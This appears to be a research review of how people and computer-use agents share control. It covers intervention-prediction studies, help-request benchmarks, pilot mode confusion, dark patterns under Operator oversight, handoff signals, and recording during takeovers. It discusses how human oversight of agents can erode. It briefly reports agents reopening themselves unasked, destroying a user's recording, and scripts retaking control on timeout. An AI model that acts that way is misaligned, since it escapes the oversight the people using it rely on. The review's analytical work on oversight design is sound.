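One measure of people's behaviour is the handback rate, which is how often the agent resumes the task after a person intervenes. This rate alone can't show that someone wanted the agent to yield sooner. A low rate may be a sign of distrust, but it can also mean that people finished the task themselves, for example by correcting the arrival date and pressing "Book". They may also have forgotten to return control, or found the last two steps quicker to do than to delegate. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how much of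 the task remained at each intervention.

The paper also leaves unclear how much of the work people did. It gives a total of 1,476 human steps, or 3.7 per task, but the averages in one of its tables imply only about 500, or 1.25 per task. Neither figure is reliable, so the timings are a better guide. On the standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person for 23.9. On the tasks people chose themselves, the agent averaged 71.7 seconds and the person 13.8. Not counting time spent watching, people therefore did about a fifth of the work by time on the standard tasks and about a sixth on their own.

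The study's 20 participants are enough to show that habits differ, but its four groups of about five people are too small to show reliably how people in general behave. The participants were all between 20 and 30, and 18 of them used AI several times a day. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some of the messier attempts are probably missing.

The groups may also reflect the situation as much as the person. The same person could be hands-off when the agent looks up a film and hands-on when it spends their money. The designers who worked with CLEO intervened differently when they were busy. An agent that classified someone as "hands-off" after a week of searches might badly misjudge how much control they want over their first hotel booking.

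### Predicting the next intervention

The researchers then tested whether models could predict, from the page and the actions so far, if the person would intervene at each step. They tried general models from 2024 and 2025, then trained two smaller open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on part of the corpus.

The main result is that training raised the two models' accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points. Gemma went from 23.9% of steps right to 85.3%, and LLaVA from 18.3% to 81.7%.

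However, people intervened in only about one step in seven, so a model that always predicts "no intervention" also gets 85.3% right. The trained Gemma model had exactly the same accuracy. It improved so much mostly because the untrained version did very badly, predicting an intervention at nearly every step.

The published rates fit a test of 251 steps with 37 interventions, which makes it possible to work out roughly what each model did:

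| Model | Interventions predicted | Predicted correctly | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no" | 0 | 0 | 37 | 85.3% |
| Always predicts "yes" | 251 | 37 | 0 | 14.7% |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | about 220 | 34 | 3 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 29 | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 25 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 21 | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 16 | 8 | 29 | 85.3% |

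When the trained model predicted an intervention, it was right half the time, compared with about one time in five for the general models. A person would therefore find its questions much less annoying. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and when it predicted no intervention, the person was only slightly less likely to step in than usual (12.3% of the time, against 14.7% overall).

In the booking example, the agent should ask whenever there is more than a 2% chance that the person isn't ready. If a 12% chance of intervention means roughly a 12% chance that the person isn't ready, the agent should ask before pressing "Book" even when the model predicts no intervention. The same model could be good enough for scrolling or opening a menu.

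Accuracy also ignores timing, so the paper adds a score that penalises predictions made too early. With the paper's penalty weight of 0.2, a model that raises one false alarm two steps early and then predicts the intervention correctly scores about 0.75. The trained Gemma model scored 0.303, barely ahead of Claude, a general model that scored 0.293 without training on the corpus.

The printed formula for the timing score, taken literally, would give about 0.68 to a model that never predicts an intervention, but the results table gives that model 0. The published scores may follow a rule that the formula leaves out, such as giving no credit without a correct prediction. Until that is clear, the counts in the table above are a better basis for judging the models.

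The researchers also trained a separate version of LLaVA for each group except the hands-off users, who had no interventions to learn from. For each group, the version trained on its own data generally timed its predictions best, which supports the idea that agents should adapt to people. The exception was the takeover group, for which the hands-on version worked better. The takeover data had only 11 interventions in 131 steps, which left little to learn from. An agent would have the same problem with a new user, and might need weeks of interventions to learn their habits.

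Leaving hands-off users out of training is reasonable, but every request to them would be a false alarm by this standard. A personal agent would have to recognise them early and leave them alone, without assuming that they would accept anything it did.

A deeper problem is that the models learn when people intervened, which isn't always when they should have. If someone was looking at their phone when the agent entered the wrong date, that step is recorded as "no intervention". A model that learned to predict these records perfectly would stay silent when people tend not to notice mistakes. To fix this, someone would have to review the tasks and mark the steps where the person would have wanted to be asked. Better models or more records of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

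### The live study

The researchers put the prediction models into PlowPilot, a new version of the extension that uses the same agent. CowPilot gave people a chance to object to every step, whereas PlowPilot prompts them only when its model predicts they are likely to intervene.

All 20 participants were invited back, and four came. Each did another ten standard tasks and ten of their own, with the model for their group. They then answered the same six questions as before, on topics such as effort, control and speed, using a scale from 1 to 7. PlowPilot did better than CowPilot on all six. Participants gave it an average of 5.25 for letting them finish faster than they would have without the agent, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot. They gave it 5.75 for not interrupting them unnecessarily.

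The paper's abstract reports a 36.8% rise in how useful people found the agent, but its results section gives an average improvement of 26.5% across six rating questions. None of these questions is directly about usefulness, so the two figures may measure different things. Both come from only four participants, so the difference between them matters little.

The prediction model may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers give it full credit because nothing else in the software changed, but the participants had already done 20 tasks with the earlier version, and those who liked it may have been more willing to return.

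Even if the software caused the improvement, the reason may have been fewer interruptions rather than good timing, since PlowPilot also removes most of CowPilot's five-second pauses. People might have been equally pleased with an agent that asked just as rarely but at random moments, or one that asked only before payments. A study could test this by having each participant use all three versions, with the order varied between participants. It would also need to count mistakes, since people can prefer an agent that interrupts less even if it makes more of them.

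### Who should start the transfer?

An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure of itself, without predicting what the person will do. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional software, tests how well this works. In one mode, an expert watches the agent, takes over when it makes a serious mistake, and then hands control back. In the other, the agent can ask the expert to do something specific. The test used VS Code, a program for writing software, and two models, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

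The results below are for the harder tasks, which take a series of steps.

| Model | Condition | Tasks solved | Times the expert helped, per task | Expert's working time, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Alone | 26.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Expert can take over | 73.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 s |
| GPT-5 | Agent can ask | 33.3% | 0.3 | 2.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Alone | 6.7% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Expert can take over | 66.7% | 3.9 | 62.4 s |
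| Qwen2.5-VL | Agent can ask | 13.3% | 0.2 | 2.6 s |

On the simpler tasks, neither model ever requested help. They solved 55.6% and 38.9% of them, the same as they did alone. When an expert could take over, both reached 100%.

The agents did badly mainly because they seldom asked for help. The percentages fit a set of 15 harder tasks, so GPT-5 made four or five requests in total and solved one more task than it had alone. When an expert could take over, the expert stepped in about 43 times and the pair solved seven more tasks than GPT-5 alone, or one for about every six interventions. GPT-5's few requests were therefore no less useful than the expert's interventions. One extra task could easily be luck, but these results don't suggest that an agent's requests are useless.

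The comparison also favours takeover. An expert who knows the right answer and can step in at any time could solve every task alone, so the high success rates partly reflect the expert's ability. The table leaves out the time the expert spent watching. GPT-5 averaged 19.8 steps per task in this mode, which would take about two minutes to watch at Xu's average of 6.5 seconds per action. Across the whole benchmark, people averaged 83.1 seconds to do a task of this level themselves. Takeover made the agent much more reliable, but it may not have saved the expert any time.

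These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting when they need help. *ProSoftArena* is still good evidence against relying only on an agent's requests for help. GPT-5 would have failed two thirds of the harder tasks if a person could step in only when it asked.

### People who can't watch the screen

Relying on people to take over on their own initiative works only if they can follow what the agent is doing. *Morae* (2025) points out that existing agents rely on people doing this by sight, which excludes many blind and low-vision users. If two hotel rooms cost the same and the agent picks one, a blind person may never learn that there was a choice, whereas a sighted person may see the other room on the page and object.

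The project began with a field study in which four blind or low-vision people used an open-source agent for their own tasks. The researchers then built an agent that pauses at decisions where the person's preference is unclear. It creates accessible options and gives feedback as the person chooses. In this report's terms, this is a pause without a takeover, because the person supplies the missing preference and the agent does the clicking.

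Blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with *Morae* than with off-the-shelf agents and could express their preferences more clearly. This is stronger support for an agent that knows when to yield than the four ratings of PlowPilot, because people got more done. But *Morae* also differed from the other agents in its accessible options and feedback, which may have helped as much as the timing of its pauses.

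The design also avoids the main weakness of learning from past interventions. The agent looks for choices the person hasn't made, so it can ask about one they would never have noticed. This should help sighted people too when the agent works behind another window. But almost every page offers choices, and most of them don't matter to the person. An agent that asked about each one would be as tiresome as one that asked for approval at every step.

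### When the agent's timing surprises the person

An agent that yields at the right moment for one person may be hard for that person to predict. People can learn a rule like "it always asks before paying" in a day. If the agent instead asks when it thinks they would step in, its behaviour depends on a model they can't see, which may change as it learns. Someone whose agent asked before last week's booking may reasonably wait for it to ask again this week, but it may not ask if their recent behaviour has moved them into a different group.

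An agent that has asked questions at the right times could make a later mistake more likely to go unnoticed. The reasons to expect this are fairly strong. People who get used to timely questions have less reason to watch, and the trained Gemma model missed almost four in five of the interventions that people made. But none of these studies tested whether people could predict when the agent would ask, so there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

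The learning could make this worse. Suppose the agent asks less often because the person seldom intervenes. The person then watches less and intervenes even more rarely, which leads the agent to ask even less. The drop in interventions would look like growing trust, even if the person had stopped watching.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on what the agent does with it. If the agent only offers control and waits for an answer, a false alarm briefly interrupts the person. If it stops and silently assumes the person is in control, each may wait for the other. The worst case is an agent that takes control back because it predicts the person has finished, which carries the same risk as returning control to the agent on a timer.

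Designers can avoid much of this by letting predictions add questions to those required by fixed rules, but never remove any. The agent would always ask before a payment, the person could always take over, and only the person could hand control back. Within those limits, the agent could learn that one person cares about the room's floor and another doesn't want to be asked about it. This is less convenient, since even a confirmed hands-off user would have to approve the booking. Under the earlier assumptions, asking one question would be worthwhile unless the agent was at least 98% sure, and no model tested on CowCorpus came close to that.

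## Whether people can tell who is in control

The right to take over at any time protects people only if they know what state the session is in, because someone who believes the agent has stopped has no reason to stop it. What they need to notice depends on how control is shared. Taking turns works only if the person notices whose turn it is, and supervision works only if they are watching the right part of the screen. When the person and the agent work at the same time, the person has to notice how the agent has understood their edits. An agent in its own window can change state out of sight, and an agent that learns when to yield control may do so unexpectedly.

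### What confused pilots

Airlines faced this problem by the early 1990s, when a computer called the flight management system could fly most of a route. Pilots gave it targets, such as an altitude, and selected a mode, which determined how it would reach them. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* counted four recent airline accidents that involved problems with modes.

In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods describe a study in which they observed ten airline crews learning to fly the Boeing 737-300 on a simulator. During the early sessions, some pilots had trouble keeping track of who was in charge of the aircraft and which targets it was following.

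They then had 20 pilots each fly a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated airliners for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers included questions and events to test whether the pilots knew which system was in charge, what its target was and what it would do next.

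Just before takeoff, researchers asked 20 pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, an automatic system controls the engines' power. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the system, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, and only three of those remembered when prompted. Of the four who did mention it, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know why it mattered. These were spoken answers, and in a real takeoff some pilots might have felt the throttles move, but most were wrong about whether they or the system would be controlling the engines.

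Later, during the descent, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The markers for that signal disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods didn't time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing information from a display is a poor way to show that something is wrong.

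Some pilots also entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would act on it. Five of the six trainees did this, a total of nine times, and two of the 14 experienced pilots did it once each. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots treated the computer like a colleague, who would understand that a new altitude meant "fly there". Someone who corrects the hotel date and then waits for the agent to continue, without pressing "Resume", makes much the same mistake.

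### Which of these problems a shared session has

The difficulty arose partly because the automation changed modes without a command from the pilot, for example on reaching an altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Feedback was also weak, because pilots had to piece together the current state from small labels on several displays. Many modes were similar too. Pilots could change altitude in at least five ways, and the same action could have different effects depending on the mode.

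Sarter and Woods illustrate the last problem with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. By their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Selecting it at that point also switched the aircraft to a mode that left the engines idling during the descent. The crew realised what had happened only ten seconds before impact.

Shared sessions have the first two problems. An agent can stop without a command from the person when it needs a password, the person starts typing or the site is sensitive. The feedback can be even weaker than in a cockpit, because the person may see only a motionless page.

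The third problem is smaller within any one product. With one controller at a time, a person needs to distinguish only four states, whereas a pilot had to follow many combinations of modes. But the same action can mean different things in different products. OpenWork's agent pauses when the person clicks in the app it is operating, while Anthropic doesn't describe such a click as a takeover in Claude Code. Someone who uses both could easily carry a habit from one to the other.

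Sarter and Woods also note that when two people can change a system without each other's agreement, each finds it harder to keep track of the system's state. This difficulty is especially relevant to a shared session, where the second party is the automation itself.

The cockpit studies suggest which mistakes to expect when people share control with an agent, and that experienced people still make them, though less often. Designers can't use the studies to predict how often these mistakes will happen with agents, because the situations differ. Pilots have months of training and standard displays, while few people read a manual before asking an agent to book a room. But a person can usually stop an agent to check what it is doing, whereas an aircraft keeps flying while the crew works that out.

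### Do people who watch an agent see what matters?

A person can know that the agent is acting and still miss what it does. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* using dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data.

The researchers built 16 websites in the style of services such as Amazon and YouTube, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people, with an average age of 31, did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The order varied between participants, and none of them knew that the study was about dark patterns.

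In the oversight condition, people watched a recording of Operator with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed. They couldn't click on the page, take over or hand control back, so the experiment tests supervision and approval rather than a live shared session.

The table shows how often people avoided some of the patterns.

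| Dark pattern | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Pressure to communicate or disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Misleading claims about what others do | 100.0% | 90.9% |
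| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of all 16 patterns | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but four of those are ties in which everyone avoided the pattern in both conditions. Oversight did better in ten tasks and worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result can change a figure by nine percentage points. For example, the fall from 40% to 25% for registration is a change from four out of 10 people to three out of 12.

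The overall improvement is more convincing, but people's watchfulness may not explain much of it. The researchers had earlier run Operator on the same websites without a person. It avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, the two groups of tasks can be compared separately:

| What Operator did in the earlier test | Average avoidance working alone | Average avoidance overseeing Operator |
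|---|---|---|
| Avoided the pattern itself (11 tasks) | 89.9% | 98.4% |
| Stopped to ask (5 tasks) | 32.8% | 54.0% |

In the first group, someone could have approved everything without looking and still done very well. In the second group, people had to decide, and they fell for the pattern almost half the time. They still did better than when they worked alone, perhaps because the agent's question made them stop and think.

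According to Tang and colleagues, participants almost always checked the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to. This suggests that people can notice it is their turn and still make the wrong decision. In the hotel booking, a person might see the agent's request to confirm, check the room and price, and miss that the date is wrong.

People often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Ending the task counts as avoiding the dark pattern, so it also contributed to the success, but it leaves people to do the task themselves.

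### What supervision costs

Tang and colleagues report that people's attention narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." That person could have described the agent's actions accurately without knowing what other options they had.

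The figures are weaker evidence for this than the interviews. After 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone, participants said they hadn't noticed a dark pattern. Each condition had about 176 answers, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance. There may also have been less to notice in the supervised tasks, since an agent can avoid a manipulative page before the person has read it.

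Supervising the agent was also tiring. Eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and its actions, and they often missed quick changes. Status text can therefore distract people from the page it is supposed to explain, and some participants read only the plan. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance whether it had picked the cheapest product.

Participants also reported feeling less in control. They were happy for the agent to fill in forms or search through settings, but they wanted to make purchases themselves and choose between reasonable options. They were annoyed when the agent chose without asking. The study relied on what people said afterwards and didn't use a standard scale to measure mental load or sense of control. Participants were also watching a video they couldn't interact with, which probably contributed to the feeling. People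 might feel more in control with a live agent that has a good takeover button.

Watching can also make people trust an agent too much. In *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that a feature like watch mode may lead people to assume that the system is safe because they can see it working. They cite an earlier study of agents that write messages, in which most people who watched the agent's actions didn't notice it leaking private information. People became more aware of the risks when the researchers gave them the privacy norms for the situation.

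This suggests that telling people what to check might help more than showing them more of the agent's work. Before making a booking, the agent could show the date, price and cancellation terms and ask the person to confirm each one. But Chen and colleagues present an argument without a new experiment, and the study they cite was about text rather than clicks in a browser. Most of them also worked on the dark-patterns experiment, so the two papers aren't independent support.

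### What users say about stepping in

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 men and two women for 30 to 40 minutes each about agents they had used outside a laboratory, such as Operator, Claude's computer use and Manus. Most of the interviewees were students or worked in technology. The researchers also analysed 221 Reddit posts.

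Interviewees said they watched agents closely, stepped in when something looked risky and wanted to confirm sensitive actions. One wanted to be asked only at "critical junctures", because constant questions were a nuisance. Another said the handover to a person needed "a clearly defined signal" of when to intervene. A third complained that agents were hard to stop mid-task.

Some of their stories sound like mode confusion. One person asked an agent about the weather, then watched it start operating their computer and wondered whether it was about to change the language. Another described agents that stopped and became unresponsive. On Reddit, someone claimed an agent "opens itself back up when you aren't paying attention". In the most damaging example, an agent accidentally ended a long screen recording and the footage was lost. That was the agent's mistake rather than mode confusion, but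 it shows why people want to know when an agent is acting.

These accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often. Zhang and colleagues chose interviewees who had used agents, and their Reddit searches included words such as "mistake" and "fault", which would tend to find complaints. They didn't count sessions where nothing went wrong, and acknowledge that they didn't design the study to measure how common the problems were.

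A larger sample wouldn't entirely solve this, because people can't report confusion they never noticed. If someone wrongly thought the agent had stopped, but it did nothing harmful, they would remember an ordinary session. The pilots had the same difficulty. After the simulator session, one told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots had more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys had suggested.

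### Comparing the signals

Products already use notices, overlays, second cursors and short messages, and designers can add a coloured border or a sound. These signals differ in what they show and in who can perceive them.

| Signal | What it can show | How a person could miss or misread it | With a screen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when the agent starts or stops | A change of control | They are looking elsewhere, or forget about it later | Works if the software announces it |
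| Overlay on the whole display | That the agent has the computer | Hard to miss, but it hides the work | Works if the overlay has readable text |
| Coloured border | Which page the agent can use | It may look the same when the agent is acting or waiting | Silent unless the designer adds text |
| Second cursor | Where the agent is acting | It is out of sight, or it is still and its meaning is unclear | Usually silent if it is only a picture |
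| Status text | What the agent is doing and will do next | They are looking at the page instead | Works, but frequent updates interrupt |
| Sound | That something has changed | They don't know what the sound means | Works, but can clash with speech |

A screen reader turns the text and controls on a screen into speech or Braille, and generally follows the input focus. If the agent takes the focus, the screen reader may start reading the field the agent is using, and the person may lose their place. They know that something has changed, but not whether the agent, the page or their own mistaken keystroke caused it.

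The rule that any key press counts as a takeover also causes problems for people who use screen readers. A sighted person can check on the agent by looking, but a screen reader user often has to press keys to move through the page. If the harness treats those keys as an intervention, the user can't find out what the agent is doing without stopping it. Designers could avoid this by making the harness ignore keys that only move the reading position, and by providing a command that reads the agent's current state aloud, for example "The agent is waiting for you".

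Pilots' problems with the missing radio signal suggest that people may be slow to realize the agent has stopped if a border or notice merely disappears. A new message, such as "Your turn", is probably better, so Claude Code's notice that it has finished is a sensible addition. Sarter and Woods also suggest using sound or touch when people's eyes are busy, and displays that show both what the automation has done and what it is likely to do next. In the hotel booking, "Paused. I won't press 'Book' until you choose Resume" would help more than "Paused" alone.

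All of this is reasoning about design, supported by evidence from other settings. The product guides show that the notices and overlays exist, but not how many people notice them or understand them correctly. The designers in Son and colleagues' first study could often guess the agent's next step, but that doesn't show that they knew who was in control.

### How to measure it

No published experiment appears to have interrupted people while they were using a computer-use agent and asked them who was in control. The dark-patterns experiment is closest in subject, but it measured choices and what people noticed about the websites. The cockpit experiment used the most similar method, asking pilots during the flight which system was in charge.

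A similar experiment with agents would be fairly simple. People would do ordinary tasks in a live shared session, with a real agent and the ability to take over. At certain moments, the software would freeze the session, cover the screen and ask three questions:

1. Who is supposed to act now: you, the agent or neither?
2. If you do nothing for the next 30 seconds, what will happen?
3. How sure are you?

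The first question has a correct answer when the system has explicit states. It may not have one when the person and the agent can work at once, because the designer never decided whose turn it was. The second question works in either case, because the researcher could save the session at that point, let a copy continue without the person, and check whether the person's prediction was right.

If the agent is acting 80% of the time and researchers ask who is in control at random moments, a person who always answers "the agent" will be right 80% of the time without noticing anything. Researchers should therefore sample each state separately, especially just after the person has touched the page, while the model is thinking and when the agent is waiting for help. They should also report separately how often people wrongly think the agent has stopped and how often they wrongly think it is working,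 because the two errors aren't equally dangerous.

Freezing the session to ask people who is in control tells them what to pay attention to, a drawback that Sarter and Woods point out in a similar method for pilots. After being asked twice, most people would start looking at the indicator. The experiment should therefore ask each person only a few times and add tests that don't involve questions. For example, the agent could stop and wait while the researcher times how long the person takes to realise that they need to act. Or the agent could prepare a booking with the wrong date, to test whether the person steps in before a simulated payment.

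To compare signals, the study would give some people a version with only a notice and others a version with a notice and a sound. It would need about 200 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong answers from 20% to 10%. If each person answers five questions, that is 40 people per version, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The study should include enough people who use screen readers to report their results separately.

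The same experiment could compare the four answers. If people usually know whose turn it is when control passes explicitly, but often mispredict an agent that works alongside them, that would be good evidence for taking turns. If taking turns confuses them just as much, the extra stopping and restarting would be harder to justify, and designers would do better to work on making the agent's mistakes reversible.

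## What the agent should see and record while the person is in control

When a person takes over to log in, they usually don't want the agent to see what they type. If the agent sees nothing during the takeover, it can't leak the password, but the person may also correct a date while they are there, and the agent may then resume without knowing about the change. Recording everything would let the agent continue accurately, but it would also capture what the person meant to keep private.

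A model can look at a screenshot that nobody keeps, and a developer can keep a recording that the model never sees. A promise that the model won't look at the screen therefore doesn't rule out recording, and a promise not to record doesn't rule out looking.

### From no record to a full log

Operator was among the more private designs because OpenAI promised not to record what people entered during a takeover. ChatGPT agent also took no screenshots while the person controlled the browser. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model doesn't need the information and "it's safer if it never sees it".

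This protected the password, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agent could still work with the person's data on any site they had logged into during a takeover. Once the person returned control, the agent's screenshots could show their address or past bookings, and OpenAI kept those screenshots with the conversation until the person deleted it.

Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* describes the opposite approach for a desktop agent. During a takeover, Bytebot logs every click, drag, scroll and key press in the same format as the agent's own actions, and takes a screenshot for each. The company wants the agent to learn from the person's actions as well as continue from them.

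Bytebot warns people not to enter anything they don't want in a screenshot. For logging in and installing programs, it offers a separate "Desktop" tab that records nothing. This works for logins the person can do in advance, but if a site asks for a password halfway through a task, typing it during the takeover would put it in the log.

A full recording makes more sense when the person sets out to make one. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes announced Record & Replay, which lets someone demonstrate a workflow on a Mac for Codex to reuse. OpenAI advises keeping secrets out of the recording. Someone recording a demonstration has decided what to show, but someone who takes over to get past a login page may not be thinking about the recording.

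If the agent keeps recording when a person opens their inbox during a takeover, it may capture messages from people who haven't agreed to this. ChatGPT's optional Computer History feature, which captures a person's activity so that they can find earlier work, raises the same problem. OpenAI advises pausing it for communications unless everyone involved has agreed.

OpenAI's cloud browser now largely avoids the conflict for passwords by using a secure sign-in form, which Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates to 25 August 2026. According to OpenAI, the model can't see the username or password entered there, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. The person fills in the form without controlling the page, so they can't change the hotel date unseen. The login remains so that later tasks can use it, and Notebookcheck points out that anyone with the cookie holding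 it could enter the account without the password or the second factor.

OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser doesn't repeat Operator's earlier promise about screenshots during a full takeover. OpenAI also doesn't explain what ChatGPT captures in the desktop app's built-in browser while it waits for the person to sign in. It may capture nothing, but people shouldn't assume that Operator's promise still applies.

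### How the agent learns that the person has finished

The agent needs to know when a takeover ends, whatever it can see in the meantime. Cloudflare changed how its remote browser handles this in 2026. In the first version, announced that April in *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings*, the script treated a new page or element as a sign that the person had finished.

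This method can fail even for a login. When a site uses two-factor authentication, submitting the password often opens a second page that asks for a code. A script that waits for a new page would resume there, before the person has entered the code. A wrong password can also reload the page and produce the same signal.

In July, Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop* introduced a formal request, pause and resume to replace the guesswork. The current reference from Cloudflare sets out the steps:

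1. The script creates a link to the live browser and sends it to the person, for example by email.
2. It sends a handoff request with instructions, such as "Please log in", and waits.
3. The person opens the link, does what is needed, and presses "Done" or "Failed".
4. Cloudflare notifies the script that the handoff is over, and whether it succeeded.
5. The script continues or deals with the failure.

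In the hotel booking, the person can now correct the date and read the cancellation terms without the script resuming just because the page has changed.

"Done" means only that the person has finished, not that the login worked. Cloudflare's sample code for the older method waits until GitHub's page contains the user's name, which is good evidence of a successful login. The sample for the new method skips that check, so it reports a successful login and opens the profile page as soon as the person presses "Done". A careful developer would wait for "Done" and then check for the username.

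Browserless' *Hybrid Automation*, a guide to a similar service, tells developers to check the page after every handoff, partly because anyone with the link can press "Done". Browserless also distinguishes more ways a handoff can end, including when the person's connection drops. The table compares the signals these services offer.

| Signal | What the script can conclude | What could still be wrong |
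|---|---|---|
| A new page loads | The page has changed | The person may be halfway through a login |
| The username appears | The login worked | The person may still be editing the form |
| "Done" | Someone with the link says they have finished | The login may have failed |
| "Failed" | The person couldn't do what the script asked | Some of their changes may already have taken effect |
| Time runs out | The wait is over | The person may still be typing |
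| The person disconnects | Nobody is using the link | They may have finished, given up or lost their connection |

Browserless ends the handoff when the last viewer has been gone for two seconds. Someone who loses their connection for longer can usually reopen the link and keep working, but the script gets no second signal when they finish. In Bytebot, by contrast, the task gets stuck in takeover mode if the person leaves the task view without releasing control.

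### When the time limit runs out

Cloudflare sets separate limits for the link and the handoff. The link lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. The handoff has no time limit unless the developer sets one, which can be up to 30 minutes.

In Cloudflare's sample, the link lasts five minutes and the handoff lasts ten. A person who opens the message after seven minutes finds that the link has expired, while the script waits another three minutes for them. Developers can avoid this by making the link last at least as long as the handoff. A handoff without a time limit can leave the script waiting for someone who never saw the message.

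If the handoff times out, the script gets the same kind of notice as when the person finishes. The sample code treats any result other than success as a failure and closes the browser. The person may lose unfinished work, but the script doesn't act on a half-completed form. If the script continued instead, it would be taking back control because time had run out. It would be better for the script to stay paused and ask the person whether they need longer.

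### One login under three rules

Suppose the agent's task is to book a hotel room and ask the hotel for a late check-in. It enters 14 May as the date, then the site asks for a login, so the person takes over. They enter their password and a code, then change the date to the 15th, which raises the price from €120 to €135. They also open the site's message page and ask for the late check-in themselves. Then they go back to the booking form and press "Done".

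What happens next depends on what the agent gets:

- **No record:** only the signal that the person has finished.
- **A fresh look:** the signal and a new screenshot of the booking form.
- **A full action log:** the signal and a list of everything the person clicked and typed, but no new screenshot.

| Possible problem | No record | Fresh look | Full action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for the login again | Can happen | Unlikely | Unlikely |
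| It changes the date back to the 14th | Can happen | Can happen, if it takes the 15th for its own mistake | Unlikely |
| It doesn't notice the higher price | Can happen | Unlikely | Can happen |
| It asks for the late check-in again | Can happen | Can happen | Unlikely |
| It takes "Done" as permission to book | Can happen | Can happen | Can happen |
| The system captures the password | No | No | Yes |

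Having no record of what the person did is mainly a danger for fixed scripts, because an agent that works from screenshots would normally look again before acting. Cloudflare's sample script, for example, opens the profile page without checking the login.

The fresh look fixes most of the factual errors, but it can't reveal the message to the hotel, which doesn't appear on the booking form. The log records that the person clicked "Send", but not whether the hotel received the message. It also omits the new price, because the site made that change, not the person. Bytebot's log would probably include the price because it contains screenshots, but those could capture even more private information.

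Even without a record of what the person did, an agent can avoid repeating some of their work by checking before each remaining step whether someone has already done it. Here, it would open the message page before writing to the hotel and find the request. The check takes a few extra seconds and works only if the site shows that the step was done.

### Keeping the actions without the secrets

A system could also log which fields the person used and which buttons they pressed, but not what they typed. The agent would learn from the log that the person edited the date and sent a message, and would get "15 May" and the new price from a new screenshot. Together, the log and screenshot would address every problem in the table except the meaning of "Done".

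Browserless' *Session Replay* describes something close to this. While a person is connected and able to act, the recording masks the contents of every text field. Browserless makes these recordings for developers to replay, not for agents to read, so it would take extra work to use them when the person hands control back to the agent.

However, Browserless warns that masking doesn't hide text the page displays, such as a card number repeated on a confirmation screen. Cloudflare's *Session recording* explains that its replays also hide what people type into fields, but developers can separately retrieve the requests the browser sent, including their contents. Those contents could include a submitted password, so a system that hides typing should also drop them during a takeover.

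The simplest addition may be a note from the person, such as "I changed the date and already messaged the hotel," which would give the agent most of the information it needs without any recording. Bytebot encourages people to explain their actions in the chat while they are in control. Browserless accepts a written comment only when the person reports a failure, although someone who logged in successfully and changed two other things has more to explain than someone who failed to log in.

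Browserless also warns developers not to pass these comments to a language model as instructions, because anyone with the link could have written them. An agent could more safely rely on a note from someone signed in to the service.

### From the changes to a new plan

Once the person hands control back, the agent can compare the new screen with the last one it saw before the takeover. In a session with one controller at a time, the agent did nothing in between, so any difference came from the person or the site. The agent can then sort the differences:

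- If the person completed a step in the plan, such as logging in, the agent drops that step.
- If they changed a value, such as the date, the agent keeps the new value and updates anything that depends on it.
- If the agent can't explain a change, it asks before doing anything that is hard to undo.

Before booking, the agent could write: "You're logged in, the date is now 15 May and the price is €135. Shall I book?" The person can then correct any wrong inference and clarify whether "Done" meant "I've logged in" or "go ahead". Bytebot similarly suggests asking the agent to summarise what it learned.

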